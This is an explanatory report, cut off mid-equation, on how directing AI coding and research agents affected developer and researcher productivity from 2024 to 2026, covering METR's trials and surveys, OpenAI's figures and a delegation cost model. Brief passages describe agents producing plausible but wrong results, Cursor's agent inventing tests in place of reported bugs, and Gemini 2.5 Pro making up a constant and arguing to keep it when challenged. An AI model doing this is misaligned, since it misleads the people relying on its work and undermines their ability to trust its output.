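# What researchers learned from directing AI coding and research agents, 2024 to 2026

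## Directing an AI agent, and how its effect on speed is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a computing cluster. The person directing it chooses and specifies the task, corrects the agent while it works, and decides whether to accept the result. Between 2024 and 2026, many programmers and AI researchers went from typing code with AI suggestions to directing agents. How much faster this made them is still disputed, partly because the gain depends on who directs the agent and what they hand over, and partly because it is hard to measure.

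An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the material gathered so far, reasons about what to do next, calls a tool to do something like open a file or run a test, reads the output, and starts again. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering, treats each action as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and on everything in the agent's context. The same instruction can therefore succeed on one run and fail on the next, and failure becomes more likely as tasks get longer. If a task needs n steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 95% per step, a twenty-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because errors can cascade. That seems too pessimistic, since an agent that runs its tests and repairs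 failed steps will succeed more often than the formula predicts, but the formula does explain how a model that nearly always writes a good function can still fail at a long task.

In 2024 the usual tools were Copilot, which proposes the next lines as a programmer types, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found while running a trial with open-source developers that they increasingly took up Claude Code and Codex during 2025. These agents, from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, edit files and run commands themselves, so a person can start one and do something else, or run several at once. By mid-August 2026 the research organisation at OpenAI was running 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher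 per calendar day, and two thirds of the researchers were running four or more agents at once at peak times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The agent-workday figures count all running time, including time when an agent makes no progress.

### One experiment, step by step

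*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. It also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Directing an agent, in the sense used here, mostly means working at levels 3 and 4.

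Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the computation a language model needs to process long documents. In a standard model, a mechanism called attention lets each word draw on every earlier word, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention lets each word draw on only some of the others, such as the nearest thousand. The researcher wants to know whether she can swap it into an already trained model.

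Before an agent can answer "Does sparse attention work?", the researcher directing it has to decide how much quality she would give up for how large a saving, on what sort of text, and whether anyone would act on the answer. This is problem framing, which means deciding what to ask and what would count as an answer before handing over any work. Agents can suggest questions too, but in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents without a director quickly dropped their own promising ideas based on poor or synthetic data.

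The experiment's design has to account for the further training the altered model will need to adapt, which might improve it for reasons unrelated to attention. The unaltered model must therefore get the same extra training on the same data, or the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing attention. An agent may well think of this, but a director who has made the mistake before will write it into the instructions.

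Suppose the agent then writes the code but makes a small error, so the restriction on attention never takes effect. The program runs, the tests pass, and the "sparse" model performs as well as the original because it is the same model. This is a plausible but wrong result, meaning output that runs, reads well and appears to answer the question but contains an error that changes the conclusion. Reading the summary will not reveal the error, but the director could find it by checking whether memory use fell, or by altering a distant word and seeing whether a single attention layer's output changes when it shouldn't. Alenezi argues that the scarce skill in this kind of work is judgment, by which he means writing a specification precise enough for an agent to execute and then catching wrong output that an ordinary test would miss. That is an opinion rather than a finding, though the example shows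 why someone might hold it.

To run the experiment, the agent submits jobs to the cluster, watches the logs and restarts any jobs that crash. The director sets the computing budget and says in advance which problems the agent may fix alone and which should stop the run.

When the results arrive, the agent can produce tables and graphs in minutes. The director checks whether the difference between the models exceeds the difference between two runs of the same model, and reads some of the outputs. She also checks how long the test documents were. If most had fewer than a thousand words, sparse and full attention did nearly the same thing on them, so the experiment did not test her question. She cuts claims from the write-up that the test doesn't support and decides whether the idea deserves a larger experiment.

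### What researchers expected in 2024

The sparse-attention task comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which reports hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work AI would take over. Owen showed them the task as a possible test for agents. Five of the eight thought that an AI able to do such tasks would significantly accelerate research.

They described their work as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results, in which an odd result or a bug can start a smaller loop. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are very important, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took far longer. All eight expected automation over the following five years to focus on coding and debugging rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Their reasons included reliability, novelty and the difficulty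 of open-ended planning.

They disagreed about the pace. Two predicted that within five years agents would implement code and experiments from a description in ordinary language. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one researcher called a 20–50% improvement in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected better assistants but little full automation. Eight forecasts are too few to carry much weight as a poll. Still, the order they predicted looks right so far. The two boldest forecasters may have been too cautious about the date, since OpenAI claimed in September 2026, based on its own measurements, to have a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

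One interview participant objected that when you do something new, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision it requires is part of the research, because you need that understanding when something goes wrong. If so, a director who saves time on the code may have more trouble with the analysis.

### Speed gain and value gain

Speed gain is how much less time a given task takes with AI, and value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers with it. The two differ because people change what they work on once some tasks take less time.

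METR (2026) gives a worked example in a note on productivity measures. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

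With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain (8/6). The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a 50% gain (12/8). The gain in value lies between the two, provided the engineer knows which tasks AI speeds up and divides the day sensibly. The exact figure depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. If we measure value as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

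The three numbers are close together when the change in speed is modest. But when the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, METR's figures are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. Someone who asks "how long would today's work have taken me without AI?" gets the 200% figure, the highest of the three.

The gap grows without limit for work that nobody would have done when it took longer. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call these "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once an agent could produce a working one at the first attempt, which cut the work from months to minutes. He had built almost none before, which suggests he did not value them much, and the two judge the gain in value to be modest.

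### What each kind of evidence can show

METR uses randomised trials to measure how AI affects developers' speed. Developers list the tasks they intend to do, each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers record how long it takes. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average times that is too large to be luck should come from the AI.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. METR's trial of early 2025 found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown. When METR later tested some of the same developers again, it estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38%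 less to 9% more. That range is consistent with a large speedup, no effect, or a small slowdown.

The interval doesn't account for selection effects, the distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. By late 2025, some developers refused to join METR's trial because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. If AI cuts the time for five of a developer's tasks by 10% and for five others by 90%, and the developer withholds the second five, the trial will find a time saving of only 10%. Recruiting more developers who do the same would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

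Running agents in parallel also makes speed harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs cannot easily say how long the first task took. A trial that assigns issues one at a time may miss any gain from running several agents at once.

Refusals don't affect usage data, because the data come from work that people did anyway. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its own technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR measured the time each person actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated time to time spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people, and was highest for the person who ran the most agents at once.

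People open Claude Code for tasks on which they expect it to help, which raises the measured speedup. For example, someone who codes for four hours at four times the old speed and spends four hours in meetings at the old speed is 2.5 times as fast overall, not 4. Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, inflate the ratio further. In a small check on eight pull requests, work that the staff member would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. The model that estimated the times also tended to give longer estimates than people did. METR therefore treats its ratios as a soft upper bound on the real gain. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* points out that counting tasks would be no better, because nine of a developer's ten pull requests may be minor documentation updates and the tenth a critical change.

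Self-reports, people's own estimates of how much AI helped, are cheap to collect, and researchers can use them to ask about value directly, which they can't do by timing tasks. But respondents have to imagine how the same month would have gone without AI. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Results also depend on who replies. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects and adjusted their estimates towards the truth, but they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

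### When handing over a task saves time

The rule below uses simple arithmetic to illustrate why the same agent can help one person and slow down another. The rule and its numbers are this report's own, not results from any study.

Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. Instructing the agent takes s minutes, checking its result takes c, and the agent succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the director notices and does the task by hand after all. The expected time is

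s + c + (1 − p)T

and handing over saves time when this is less than T, that is, when

p > (s + c)/T.

For a three-hour task with 15 minutes of instruction and 30 of checking, the threshold is 45/180, or 25%, so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. At p = 50%, the expected time is 135 minutes, a saving of a quarter. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up, reports that agents' success rate without human help on tasks of two to four hours was 23% in March and 46% in October, which would move such a task from just below the threshold to well above it. This comparison is loose because the instruction and checking times are guesses and, as Infobae notes, OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegate.

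The success rate an agent needs depends on how quickly the person could do the task alone. Someone who knows the program well may need only 60 minutes, so the same 45 minutes of instructing and checking require a success rate of 75%. If checking takes as long as doing the work, no success rate is high enough. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability had worried that having to inspect unreliable work could cancel the benefit of automating it.

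Each task still takes some of the director's time, however many agents are running. The formula includes the director's time but not the agent's, on the assumption that the director does something else while waiting. A director who spends 45 minutes on each task can direct at most ten tasks in an eight-hour day, even if the agents never fail.

So far the director has caught every failure. Now let some through. Say that 50% of results are correct, the director rejects 40% and redoes them by hand, and the remaining 10% are wrong but look right. Each of those costs 600 minutes later, when someone has to trace the error and repeat whatever depended on it. The expected time is

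45 + 0.4 × 180 + 0.1 × 600 = 177 minutes,

against 180 by hand. The agent's share of correct results has not changed, and nearly the whole saving has gone. If slightly more errors got through, about 11% instead of 10%, the director would do better without the agent.

Better checking can recover the lost time. If another 15 minutes of checking per task caught every wrong result, the expected time would fall to 150 minutes. But the extra time only helps if the director knows what to check. In the sparse-attention experiment, a director could spend it rereading the agent's summary and still accept a model in which nothing had changed.

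## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slowed down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of METR's early 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. The trial is stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down.

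### How the trial worked

All 16 developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes to the code). The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell programming language. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and their reviewers held contributions to a high standard.

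The developers worked on real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. Before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on a task, they forecast how long the task would take with and without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave each developer a short live training session, paid them $150 an hour, and asked them to record their screens. Developers reported only the time they spent actively working, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

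Because the developers defined their tasks before random assignment, AI couldn't improve the result by generating longer code or splitting one change into several. Earlier field studies had found 14% to 51% more output with AI, but they counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which can all rise without anyone getting more done. Other experiments timed fixed but artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues, for instance, found that programmers were 56% faster with Copilot at writing a very basic web server, a program that probably resembles many examples in the models' training data.

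A simple comparison of average times in METR's trial gives a slowdown of 34%. That is too high, because chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had forecast that those would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that makes tasks vary. The forecast stands in for difficulty, so β captures the difference between tasks that looked equally hard in advance. It comes to about 0.17, and since the equation uses logarithms, the change in time is e^β − 1, or 19%. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

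The estimate held up under several checks. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own time reports. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate the time for later changes. Extreme assumptions about those tasks gave slowdowns between 14% and 23%. However, the original interval excludes zero by only two percentage points, and it becomes somewhat wider when the calculation allows for the choice of developers as well as tasks. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that AI slowed these developers down at all, though much harder to believe that it saved them 20%.

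### The felt and the measured effect on a two-hour task

Suppose a task takes two hours without AI. The table shows how long it would take with AI according to each group's average estimate and according to the trial.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 91 minutes |
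| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes (interval 122 to 167) |

The developers expected AI to save them 29 minutes and later thought it had saved them 24, but they actually lost 23. After doing the work, they had corrected only five minutes of a 52-minute error in their estimate.

The developers had little opportunity to notice the slowdown. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who finished in 143 minutes with AI couldn't see that it would have taken two hours without it. Their estimates before and after the work also answered different questions. Before, they estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. Afterwards, they gave a single figure, from memory, for the effect of AI across all their work. METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last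 task.

The developers' forecasts were good in other respects. Tasks they expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They also had some sense of which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. But they used AI on too many tasks. If they had used it only on the top third, they might have taken about as long overall as they would have without it, although estimates from a third of the data are very uncertain.

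### Where the time went

METR paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues discarded faulty recordings and those that didn't match the reported times, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reading its output. The share of time with no visible activity also rose somewhat.

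Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the developers' time, and waiting took about 4%. On the 143-minute task, that would be 13 and 6 minutes. These figures are rough because the people labelling the videos started with the shorter ones and many developers didn't record small changes after a review. The categories also don't show how much time a failed attempt took, since that time is spread over prompting, waiting, reading and testing. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the solution himself.

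Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up. The rule in the previous section implies that handing over work that succeeds 44% of the time saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 44% of the time the work would take by hand. For a ten-minute edit, writing the prompt and checking the result would have to take less than 4.4 minutes. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used.

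Acceptance also overstates success, because accepted code usually needed more work. Every developer reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes.

### Nineteen tasks on one project

The sole active maintainer of jsdom, one of the projects in the trial, later described his tasks in detail. jsdom reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript so that programmers can automate tasks such as testing web pages. It has just over a million lines of code, and he has run it since 2012. He worked on the trial at weekends in March and April 2025 and completed nineteen tasks in about 31 hours, nine with AI allowed and ten without.

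Two of the AI tasks went far over his estimates. He expected to write a large batch of tests in an hour, but it took 4 hours 20 minutes, and an investigation into slow tests took more than four hours instead of 30 minutes. These overruns alone don't show that AI caused the delays, because he also misjudged tasks he did without it. One took 90 minutes instead of 60, and another took 6 minutes instead of 20. He trusts the trial's overall estimate more than any story about a single task, which seems right.

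The tests were for known bugs, and jsdom has conventions for writing them. For example, each test should link to the original bug report and reproduce exactly what the user reported. Although the neighbouring folders held plenty of examples, Cursor's agent left out the links, repeated the test's name where it didn't belong, and invented things to test in place of the reported bug. An invented test is a plausible but wrong result, because it can run and pass while the old bug could come back unnoticed.

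He therefore had to check everything and keep revising his prompt. Eventually the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, but then its output got much worse, perhaps because the session had grown too long. Starting a new session with the same prompt fixed the problem only temporarily.

He had expected the models to do better at implementing web standards, which describe what a browser should do in steps that already read almost like code. But the models tended to rely on what they had learned in training, which was often out of date, instead of the text of the standard. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numbered constant for a new type of web page styling rule. It made up the value 16 and, when he objected, generated arguments for keeping it. He knew that the designers of web standards had stopped assigning these constants to new types of rule, and why. Someone without that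 expertise could easily have accepted the constant, since it matched the code around it.

He found some of the repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do all of it became a kind of game, but he didn't think the work went faster. On the tasks without AI, he wrote code he understood, and the screen recording kept him from getting distracted.

### The explanations that Becker and colleagues tested

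Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and considered five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so the evidence about causes is much weaker than the evidence for the overall result.

Any explanation of the slowdown has to account for why the developers kept using AI when they were free to ignore it on every task. If they had judged its effect correctly, it should not have slowed them down. One likely factor is that they were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. Their forecasts clearly show the optimism, but nobody measured how much unnecessary use it caused. The developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that AI reduced the effort, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues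 list this second explanation as unclear, and both could be true.

The other four likely factors concern why AI helped so little:

- The developers knew their projects very well. For the second half of the tasks, they rated in advance how familiar the work was and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on those that needed little looking up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. It fits a developer's remark that AI saved him three hours the first time he worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone records a change.
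- The AI was unreliable. The acceptance rate and the time spent cleaning up are direct measurements, so this factor has firm evidence behind it, although they don't show how much of the slowdown it caused.
- The projects were large and complicated. Developers described agents that changed unrelated parts of the code or introduced as many errors as they fixed. Beyond these comments, the main support is a comparison with earlier experiments, which used small new programs and found speedups. Those experiments differed in other ways too.
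- Much of what the developers knew was not written down. One gave the example of a line that had to stay for the sake of an odd case involving older data, which the model had no way to know about. The evidence here comes almost entirely from what developers said.

These three factors overlap. A maintainer of a large, old project usually knows it well and has a lot of unwritten knowledge about it, so a trial of 16 such people can't show which factor matters most.

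The six unlikely explanations are mostly about how METR ran the trial. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Developers who completed every task they had committed to took 21% longer with AI, so skipped tasks probably didn't distort the result. Reviewers of the recordings found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 tasks and no AI use in about 16% of the tasks that allowed it, but neither is enough to explain the result. Other ways of measuring time and estimating the effect also produced slowdowns, and the developers mostly used the leading models of the time.

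AI may also have slowed developers down by encouraging them to do more within each task, though the evidence is unclear. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if AI had no effect. If the extra code was useful, AI was more valuable than the speed figures suggest. But the code may have been longer without doing more, and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

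The trial may also have changed how developers behaved. Several said that taking part sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. Yet the estimated slowdown did not clearly differ between those who used AI as usual and those who experimented or used it as much as possible.

### Would more practice have helped?

The most common objection to the trial is that its participants didn't know how to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Directing an agent inside a million-line project is a different skill from asking a chatbot for a function, and half an hour of training may not be enough to learn it.

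The best evidence for the objection is Quentin Anthony, a PhD student whose tasks took 38% less time with AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* identifies him as the only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience and argues that these tools take a long time to learn. Anthony attributes the difference more to approach than to ability. In comments reported by The Decoder (2025), he says that developers treat language models as a "magic bullet" and spend too long with them because the models so often seem close to a solution. On his account, a director needs to learn when to give up on the agent.

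The Pragmatic Engineer also cites its own survey of about 200 engineers, in which people who had used AI tools for less than six months were more likely to view them negatively. Practice could explain that, but so could a selection effect. Many of the engineers who didn't use AI said they had tried it, found it disappointing and stopped. People who get little from a tool rarely keep using it for six months, so the remaining users will look satisfied even if they gained nothing from practice.

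Becker and colleagues tested in several ways whether practice with AI tools reduced the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and earlier use of Copilot or chatbots made no difference either. The slowdown also stayed about the same when the researchers left out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did, though it should have shrunk if the developers had been learning quickly. The researchers also grouped tasks by the developer's hours of Cursor use so far, including hours during the trial, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

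The original analysis showed a speedup of about 25% for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but that group contained only one developer. After the paper appeared online, a second developer reported that he had answered incorrectly and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and with both developers in the group, the estimated effect is roughly zero.

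It isn't clear how much faster Anthony was, because the 16 developers did only about fifteen of the 246 tasks each, which makes individual estimates very imprecise. Ruby, another participant, reports in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that his own interval ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. The Decoder counts Anthony among four developers who sped up. But an estimate from fifteen tasks has a margin of error about four times as wide as one from 246. If AI had slowed all 16 developers by the same 19%, four or five would still appear to have sped up by luck, and the chance that at least one would look as fast as Anthony is about one in four. This rough calculation assumes that everyone did the same number of tasks with the same amount of variation. The trial can't establish whether Anthony's speedup was real or due to luck.

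A speedup among heavy users would also be ambiguous. Becker and colleagues point out that people who have relied on AI for hundreds of hours may have become slower without it, which would make AI look better even if they were no faster with it than before.

The maintainer of jsdom had no significant experience with coding agents before the trial, but he doubts that this was a major reason for his slowdown. He found Cursor's agent easy to learn. He thought he could have got more from it by writing standing instructions for the project and building extra tools, such as one that converts web standards into a format the models handle better. He judged that for nine tasks over a few weekends, this preparation would take more time than it saved. In a full-time job it might save time overall, and a short trial would miss that benefit.

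A few dozen hours of practice didn't noticeably help these developers, which narrows the objection. Several hundred hours of practice, or a project set up for agents, might have helped, but the trial has almost no data on either.

### The tools were from early 2025

The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with tools that are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most common models in the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled. Anthropic had released Claude Code in late February, but only as a research preview. The jsdom maintainer tried it once and gave up because of a networking problem on his computer.

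Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't predict how later models would perform, even for the same developers and projects. It also doesn't apply to people working on small new programs or in unfamiliar code, where the researchers think AI could already have helped substantially. They also report preliminary evidence from agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted some of the same projects' tasks alone. The agents often got the main function right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Strict reviewers won't accept a change until someone fixes these problems, so a later model that avoided them could save a lot of time without being any better at writing the main function. METR has since repeated the trial with newer tools, but the selection effects described earlier make the new estimate hard to trust.

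The way people use agents has also changed. In the trial, developers mostly worked on one task at a time and watched the agent as it ran. The jsdom maintainer says he would now write detailed descriptions of all nine AI tasks, with implementation hints, and start nine agents at once. If one spent half an hour searching for a file, he would lose little time, because he would be reviewing another agent's code in the meantime.

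## Later measurements: a repeat trial, a survey, and counts of code and releases

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result of the first. METR (2026) published the estimates in February but warned readers not to rely on them. The trial's main problem was that many developers no longer want to work without AI. The other large measurements of 2026 avoid this problem by asking people how much AI helps or counting the code they produce, but neither method directly measures how much more useful work people get done.

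### METR's second trial

Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As in the first trial, they described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

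The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. If we pool the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, the saving is about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more. Even without the problems METR describes, the trial would not establish that AI saved these developers time. Bowley (2026) objects in *METR's developer productivity research* to posts that presented the 18% as a proven productivity boost.

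The evidence that AI's effect changed between the trials is better. If the effect had not changed, a swing from 19% more time to 18% less would arise by chance about one time in forty, according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. However, only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may have been those AI had slowed down least.

### How each problem affects the estimate

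Most of the problems METR lists would make AI look less helpful than it is. Developers who refuse to do half their work without AI are missing from the trial, and they are probably the ones who expect the most from AI. One developer who did take part compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The argument that leaving out such developers hides some of AI's benefit assumes that people who expect large gains get them. That may not be true, since developers in the first trial expected large savings and were slowed down.

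The case is stronger for the withheld tasks, because developers in the first trial had some sense of which tasks suited AI. Ruby had already held back tasks in that trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended work that was hard to describe as a neat task. METR believes the problem had grown since then.

The size of the distortion is unknown. METR found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. If the new developers held back a third of their tasks, all tasks were equally long, and AI would have halved the time for the missing ones, their true saving would be 19% instead of 4%. If they held back only one task in twenty, it would be about 6%.

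The lower pay probably made both kinds of selection worse. A developer might put up with twenty hours of slow work for $150 an hour but refuse it for $50. This pushes the estimate in the same direction and makes the increase in refusals a less reliable measure of how much more developers had come to value AI. METR thinks, based on its interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the increase.

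Unfinished tasks could have a similar effect. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If they gave up on the ones that turned out to be slow, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

When a developer works on something else while an agent runs, timing errors can make AI look slower or faster than it is. AI looks slower if she records the whole hour the agent ran, and faster if she records only the minutes she spent instructing and checking it, leaving out time lost switching between tasks. METR doesn't report which error was more common.

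Other problems make it hard to tell what the time saving is worth. Some developers said that the quality of the code, or the number of tests and amount of documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. Others had moved towards tasks that agents do well. If they chose those tasks mainly because agents had made them quick, the time saved on them overstates the gain in value.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases the second conclusion mostly on conversations with the participants, and calls the trial itself very weak evidence for the size of the change.

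METR has considered several other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more, so that developers would accept working without AI. It could give everyone the same tasks, though these would be less like their real work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers could then not hold back individual tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR does not appear to have published another trial since.

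### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The largest group was the 129 who were academics or PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed something. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3 times. On the three questions about value, the median respondent estimated that their work was worth between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI.

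METR had expected a wider gap between speed and value, and gives an example of how one could arise. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 plus 120), so the speed gain is 3.9 times, even if AI didn't help with the other 36 hours and the website hardly matters. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's staff polls reason this way when they report large gains.

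Value is better to ask about but harder to estimate. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and then what fraction of the value they would have delivered without it. Someone who would have needed two months for one month's work should answer "half" to the second question, yet the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. It expected this question to produce the largest numbers, because dividing work among several people is inefficient, but it did not clearly do so.

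Respondents also estimated their value gain at other dates, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. A different group of developers, in METR's first trial, which centred on March 2025, had forecast that AI would make them about 1.3 times as fast, but it slowed them down. Agreement among self-reports is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

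METR examined the seven people who claimed a value gain of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge. Because these were the most extreme answers, they are weak evidence about whether someone who reports a gain of 1.5 times is also exaggerating.

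METR's staff reported the smallest value gains, while people who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger ones. The larger figures could mean that practice helps people get more value from AI, or that people who believe AI is valuable use it more. The sample is also unusual. METR recruited many respondents through GitHub, academic directories and its staff's professional contacts, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

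The survey also asked what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR regards this as weak evidence too. Nobody had to pay, an employer usually gets most of the benefit when an employee becomes more productive, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated salary.

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains, since they may judge more soberly than the people doing the work. Even an accurate answer would apply only to individuals. If everyone on a team writes code twice as fast and then waits for the same reviewer, the team will not produce twice as much.

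### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on engineers' use of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, during which they opened 196,212 pull requests.

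The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. That comparison includes everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate comes from a model of the form

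log y = α + δ + β₁·A + β₂·log(1 + C) + ε

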